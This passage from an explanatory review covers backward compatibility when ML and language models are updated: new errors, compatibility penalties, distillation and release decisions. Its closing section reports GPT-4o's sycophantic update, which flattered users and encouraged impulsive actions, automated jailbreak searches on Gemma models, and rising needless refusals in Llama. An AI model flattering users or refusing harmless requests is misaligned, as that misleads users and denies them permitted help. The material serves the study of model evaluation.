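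They also took equally large samples of questions for which both search methods had succeeded. In these samples, 9 of 143 answers went from right to wrong with BGE, 2 of 156 with E5 and 9 of 125 with SPLADE. These rates are lower, but they apply to a much larger group of more than 6,300 questions. Scaled up, they imply roughly 400 broken answers for BGE, 80 for E5 and 460 for SPLADE, well above the 24, 33 and 19 that came with a broken search. The samples are too small for precise estimates, especially for E5, but they suggest that most of the broken answers came from searches that counted as successful. Such a search could keep one of the passages a question needs and lose another. Measuring new errors only in the search component would miss those cases, so the final output is worth checking too.

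Keeping the old component alongside the new one can prevent many of the losses. Irankhah and Arif merged the old and new rankings while still returning only ten passages. One method alternates between the two lists. The other, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage a score of 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) in each list and adds the scores, so passages that rank high in both come first.

On Natural Questions with BGE, fusion cut the losses from 97 to 23, but it also cut the net gain from 1,177 searches to 873. It prevented 74 new errors and gave up 378 repairs, about five for each error prevented. On HotpotQA, taking turns improved both figures for all three models. With BGE, it reduced losses from 143 to 40 and raised the net gain from 604 to 669. Passing on all the results from both lists keeps every passage that BM25 found, but the language model may then have to read up to 20 passages, and its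 answers can still change.

People also use language models as graders, and replacing the grader can change any decision that depends on its scores. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of four model families to grade search results from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with human ones. With the same simple prompt, updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of questions and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. The same update raised agreement on both sets when the prompt was more structured.

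The new errors under the simple prompt can't be 28% of the old model's correct grades, as the paper describes them, because the fall in agreement alone means that the new model lost at least 35% of those grades. The 28% fits if it is a share of all grades, in which case the new model got nearly half of the old model's correct grades wrong. An error can be as small as a 2 instead of a 3, which may not matter to everyone who uses the grades.

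Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how such a change affects a selection. They had two versions of Mistral Small score 300 machine learning research proposals, as an automated system might when choosing which ideas to pursue. After the update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the selection depended largely on how the system broke ties. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

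## Reducing new errors and deciding whether to release

A team that finds too many new errors in an update can train the new model again, this time with an extra cost for making them. Bansal and colleagues proposed such a compatibility penalty in 2019 and called it dissonance. Training normally works by reducing a number called the loss, L, which is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. The penalty raises the loss on cases that the old model got right:

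total loss = L + λ × L, if the old model was right

total loss = L, if the old model was wrong

The developer chooses λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting λ = 1 doubles the weight of every case the old model got right. The new model can still make new errors, but when λ is above 0, training puts more weight on avoiding them than on fixing old ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried two versions of the penalty that compare the new model's predictions with the old model's instead of with the right labels. One encourages imitation on every case, so the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. The other encourages imitation only where the old model was right. Both did worse than the simple penalty on all three prediction tasks. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the old model's unreliable probabilities. If the old model correctly predicted a death but gave it only a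 55% chance, the new model learned to give it a similarly low probability.

They then trained models with many values of λ and plotted performance against compatibility. For logistic regression, the curves were fairly flat at first, so a developer could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance. Beyond that, each further gain meant giving up more performance.

Srivastava and colleagues tried the penalty on the CIFAR-10 photographs with swapped car and truck labels. Overall accuracy and compatibility improved, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the overall figure and did not reach that of a new model trained on clean labels.

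Surprisingly, the penalty raised accuracy, although it is meant to give some up. The swapped labels may explain this, because training checks the old model's predictions against the same faulty labels. If a car is labelled "truck" and the old model classifies it as a car, the old model counts as wrong and the bad example gets no extra weight. Suppose 30% of the car and truck labels are swapped and the old model recognises every car and truck. At λ = 1, the correctly labelled examples count double, so the bad labels have only 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1.4) ≈ 18% of the total weight. But a real old model makes mistakes, and when a mistake matches a swapped label, the penalty reinforces that label.

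This was the only training remedy in the 2020 paper, and it came from the earlier work. Srivastava and colleagues themselves proposed measuring compatibility and inspecting the new errors, and they left better training methods to others.

Microsoft also released an open-source library for this work, Backward Compatibility ML. Its *Project Overview* describes loss functions with an adjustable penalty and interactive charts that show how much two models' errors overlap and which classes the new errors fall in. A chart by class would have shown the problem with "0" and "l" in the receipt example. It would probably not have revealed the damaged comedy reviews, because they were spread over both classes.

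### Imitating the old model

Yan and colleagues tested the same penalty, with λ = 1, on much larger collections of photographs. They compared it with their own method, focal distillation, which penalises every difference between the new model's scores and the old model's, and does so six times as heavily where the old model was right. Each table cell gives the share of test images that were new errors, followed by the new model's total error rate.

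| Update | Ordinary training | Simple penalty | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data (ImageNet) | 6.4%, 30.3% | 5.7%, 29.3% | 2.4%, 30.5% |
| Retraining on the same data (iNaturalist) | 7.8%, 41.1% | 11.1%, 45.5% | 2.7%, 41.8% |
| Larger network (ImageNet) | 4.9%, 25.9% | 3.8%, 24.4% | 2.9%, 26.5% |
| Twice as many classes (ImageNet) | 8.1%, 23.7% | 7.7%, 23.7% | 7.4%, 25.1% |

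The penalty made results clearly worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a λ that preserves the old model's correct predictions without making the new model memorise them.

Imitation worked much better here than it had for Bansal and colleagues, probably because the old model was a good one this time, whereas theirs had been trained on only 200 examples. But the first two rows make the method look better than it is, because the new model was no better than the old one even without imitation. A perfect copy of the old model would make no new errors, but there would be no reason to release it. The larger network is a more realistic test. There, focal distillation avoided two new errors per 100 images but reduced the accuracy gain from 4.4 points to 3.7. The simple penalty avoided about one new error per 100 images and made the model more accurate, which many teams would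 prefer.

The same researchers also averaged the scores of 16 networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. When both the old and the new model were averages of this kind, new errors fell to 1.7% on ImageNet. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain why in *ELODI*. Each network's scores vary randomly, and averaging m networks divides the variance by m. With enough networks, two averages built from the same design and data should almost always agree. Different designs also differ in their average scores, so some new errors remain however many networks the team adds.

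Running 16 networks on every photograph takes too much computation for most products. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a single model to match the networks' average output, which moves the extra computation from use to training. Ideally the old model was trained the same way, so a team would need to plan for updates before its first release.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted imitation to language models. Companies often take a general model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for one task such as summarising conversations. When a new general model comes out, they have to train the adapter again. MUSCLE adds another round of training, in which the adapter learns to match the new model on each piece of text it predicts correctly and the old model on each piece it gets wrong. Both models are needed during training, but only the new one has to run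 afterwards.

The best result came from updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, where new errors fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions. But accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%. If new errors had fallen only in proportion to total errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, so more than half of the improvement may come from the model being more accurate overall. The method did little when the old model was very weak. In an update from Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, new errors hardly changed and accuracy fell by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases, but they did not test this.

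Adding new classes is a harder case, as the last row of the table shows, because each new class is another wrong label the model could give an old image. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) address this by adding a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores during training. The model must then learn the old classes more firmly to get them right despite the bonus, which the developers remove before release. This alone would leave the new classes poorly learned, so the researchers also train the model to imitate both the old model and an ordinary new model trained on all the classes.

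In their tests, the old model was trained on half the classes and the new one on all of them. New errors fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and from 9.2% to about 6.0% on ImageNet. One version of the method also slightly improved overall accuracy, while the other lost about a point on ImageNet. The method requires training an extra model and finding the right size of bonus for each dataset. These figures do not show how much it would help with the updates Srivastava and colleagues studied, in which the set of labels stayed fixed.

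### Sending risky cases back to the old model

A team that cannot retrain the new model, or has already released it, can still use the old one for some requests, but choosing which ones is difficult. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that an answer is a new error and found none that worked for every task and update. The new model's low confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measuring how differently the two models rated the same answer often helped.

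In three tests, they then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Choosing 10% of requests at random would catch about 10% of the new errors.

| Update and task | New errors caught by comparing the models | New errors caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | 18 of 45 | −0.3 points |
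| Llama 3 to 3.1, basic programming | 8 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, another programming test | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +1.8 points |

The fallback failed to correct most new errors in every test. It also loses a correct answer whenever it switches to the old model on a question that only the new model got right. In the mathematics test, it corrected 12 answers but must have made about 16 others wrong. The 1.8-point gain in the last row is only about three problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning sign after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

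Predicting new errors is harder still in real use, because nobody knows beforehand which questions the old model would get right. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 as a warning sign (0.5 is guessing) when the researchers looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59 to 0.63 across all the questions. The score drops because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, and sending those back to the old model gains nothing. Comparing the models also requires their internal scores, which companies that sell access to closed models usually do not provide.

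### The release decision

None of these methods removes every new error, so someone must still decide whether to release the update. The character-recognition update repaired 200 cases in every 1,000 and added 70 new errors. It reduces harm overall if a new error does less than about 2.9 times the harm that a repair prevents (200 ÷ 70). For the doctor, who no longer checks the model's predictions for her elderly patients, a new error could easily do more harm than that.

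An update often helps different people from the ones it harms. In the receipt example, most users get a better text reader, but the fraud team's filter breaks. The developers may not know that the filter exists, so it is worth asking customers before a release what they have built on the old version.

Holding back the update protects the fraud team but leaves everyone else with the 200 mistakes the update would have fixed. Waiting makes most sense when the developers can soon fix the cause of the new errors, such as swapped labels. Keeping the old version available is often a better compromise. The fraud team could keep using the old reader for its blacklist while everyone else moves to the new one, but both systems would then need maintenance.

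Warning users takes less effort, but it may not help much. Bansal and colleagues considered teaching users where the new model fails and saw several obstacles. Experts don't have time to retrain after every update, an update can change too many things to relearn, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in a way people understand. Showing the model's confidence with each answer could help, but that confidence is often unreliable. A warning works best when the new errors follow a simple rule, because a doctor can act on an instruction like "check all elderly patients again".

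Accepting a loss of compatibility is sometimes the right choice. Srivastava and colleagues concede that poor compatibility on a test set may not mean worse performance in use, because the test may contain cases that rarely come up. Where the stakes are low, they say, it may be better to give up compatibility for accuracy. What users want can also change, and then the old model's "correct" answers are no longer the right standard. A team therefore cannot base a release decision on BTC and BEC alone. It also needs to know how often the affected cases occur and how serious an error would be.

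### Applying the idea to safety behaviour

The 2020 paper is about reliability, including in high-stakes work such as healthcare. It does not discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) briefly mentions that updates to language models raise alignment concerns, especially when a model's output leads directly to actions, but its method is for image search.

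In principle, the idea is easy to extend. If the old model refused to help with a crime and the new one helps, that is a new error, and so is a dishonest answer where the old model gave an honest one. But people disagree about whether a model should answer a question about drug doses, whereas a photograph of a truck has an agreed label. One developer could count the new model's answer as a new error and another as a repair.

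OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how much depends on that judgement. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and began restoring the previous version the following Monday, which took about a day.

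The update generally scored well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

A case-by-case comparison would have caught the sycophancy only if the test had included conversations that invite flattery and the graders had marked flattering answers as wrong. The trial users did compare the versions, and they judged the new one an improvement. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes probably made the sycophancy worse. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that the ratings had probably helped to cause.

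OpenAI has not published how many answers got worse, so we cannot tell from this case whether BTC would have given a useful warning. The case does support the simpler precautions of keeping the old version ready and taking testers' doubts seriously when the scores look good. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release, even without exact measurements.

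*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that draw harmful answers from Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4, with Gemma 2 in between, so safety got worse in one update and recovered in the next. Gemma 3 was the first of these models to accept images, and the researchers suspect that this change disrupted its safety training. They cannot rule out other changes in training, or that the search found more weaknesses to exploit because the model was more capable.

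*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found much more stability within model families. On a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both gave harmful responses less than 0.12% of the time, so new errors of that kind must have been very rare. Needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% of harmless cases. The share of harmless cases that were new errors could be anywhere from 2%, if the newer model repaired none of the old refusals, to 8.6%, if it repaired all of them.

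Counting refusals is a poor substitute for judging whether responses are harmful. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than older ones, while a newer Qwen model refused more. A drop in refusals could mean that a model has become less safe, or that it has stopped turning down harmless requests. The Gemma researchers found that counting every non-refusal as a successful attack inflated their success rates by a factor of two to three, and by more when they reused attacks from another generation.

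When they reused attacks this way, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. Most of the prompts that drew harmful answers from Gemma 3 would therefore count as new errors compared with Gemma 2. The figure exaggerates the change, because the search selected prompts that worked on one particular model. Still, a developer who tests each new version only with the attacks that worked on the last one would miss most of its weaknesses, so developers need to run a new search for each version.
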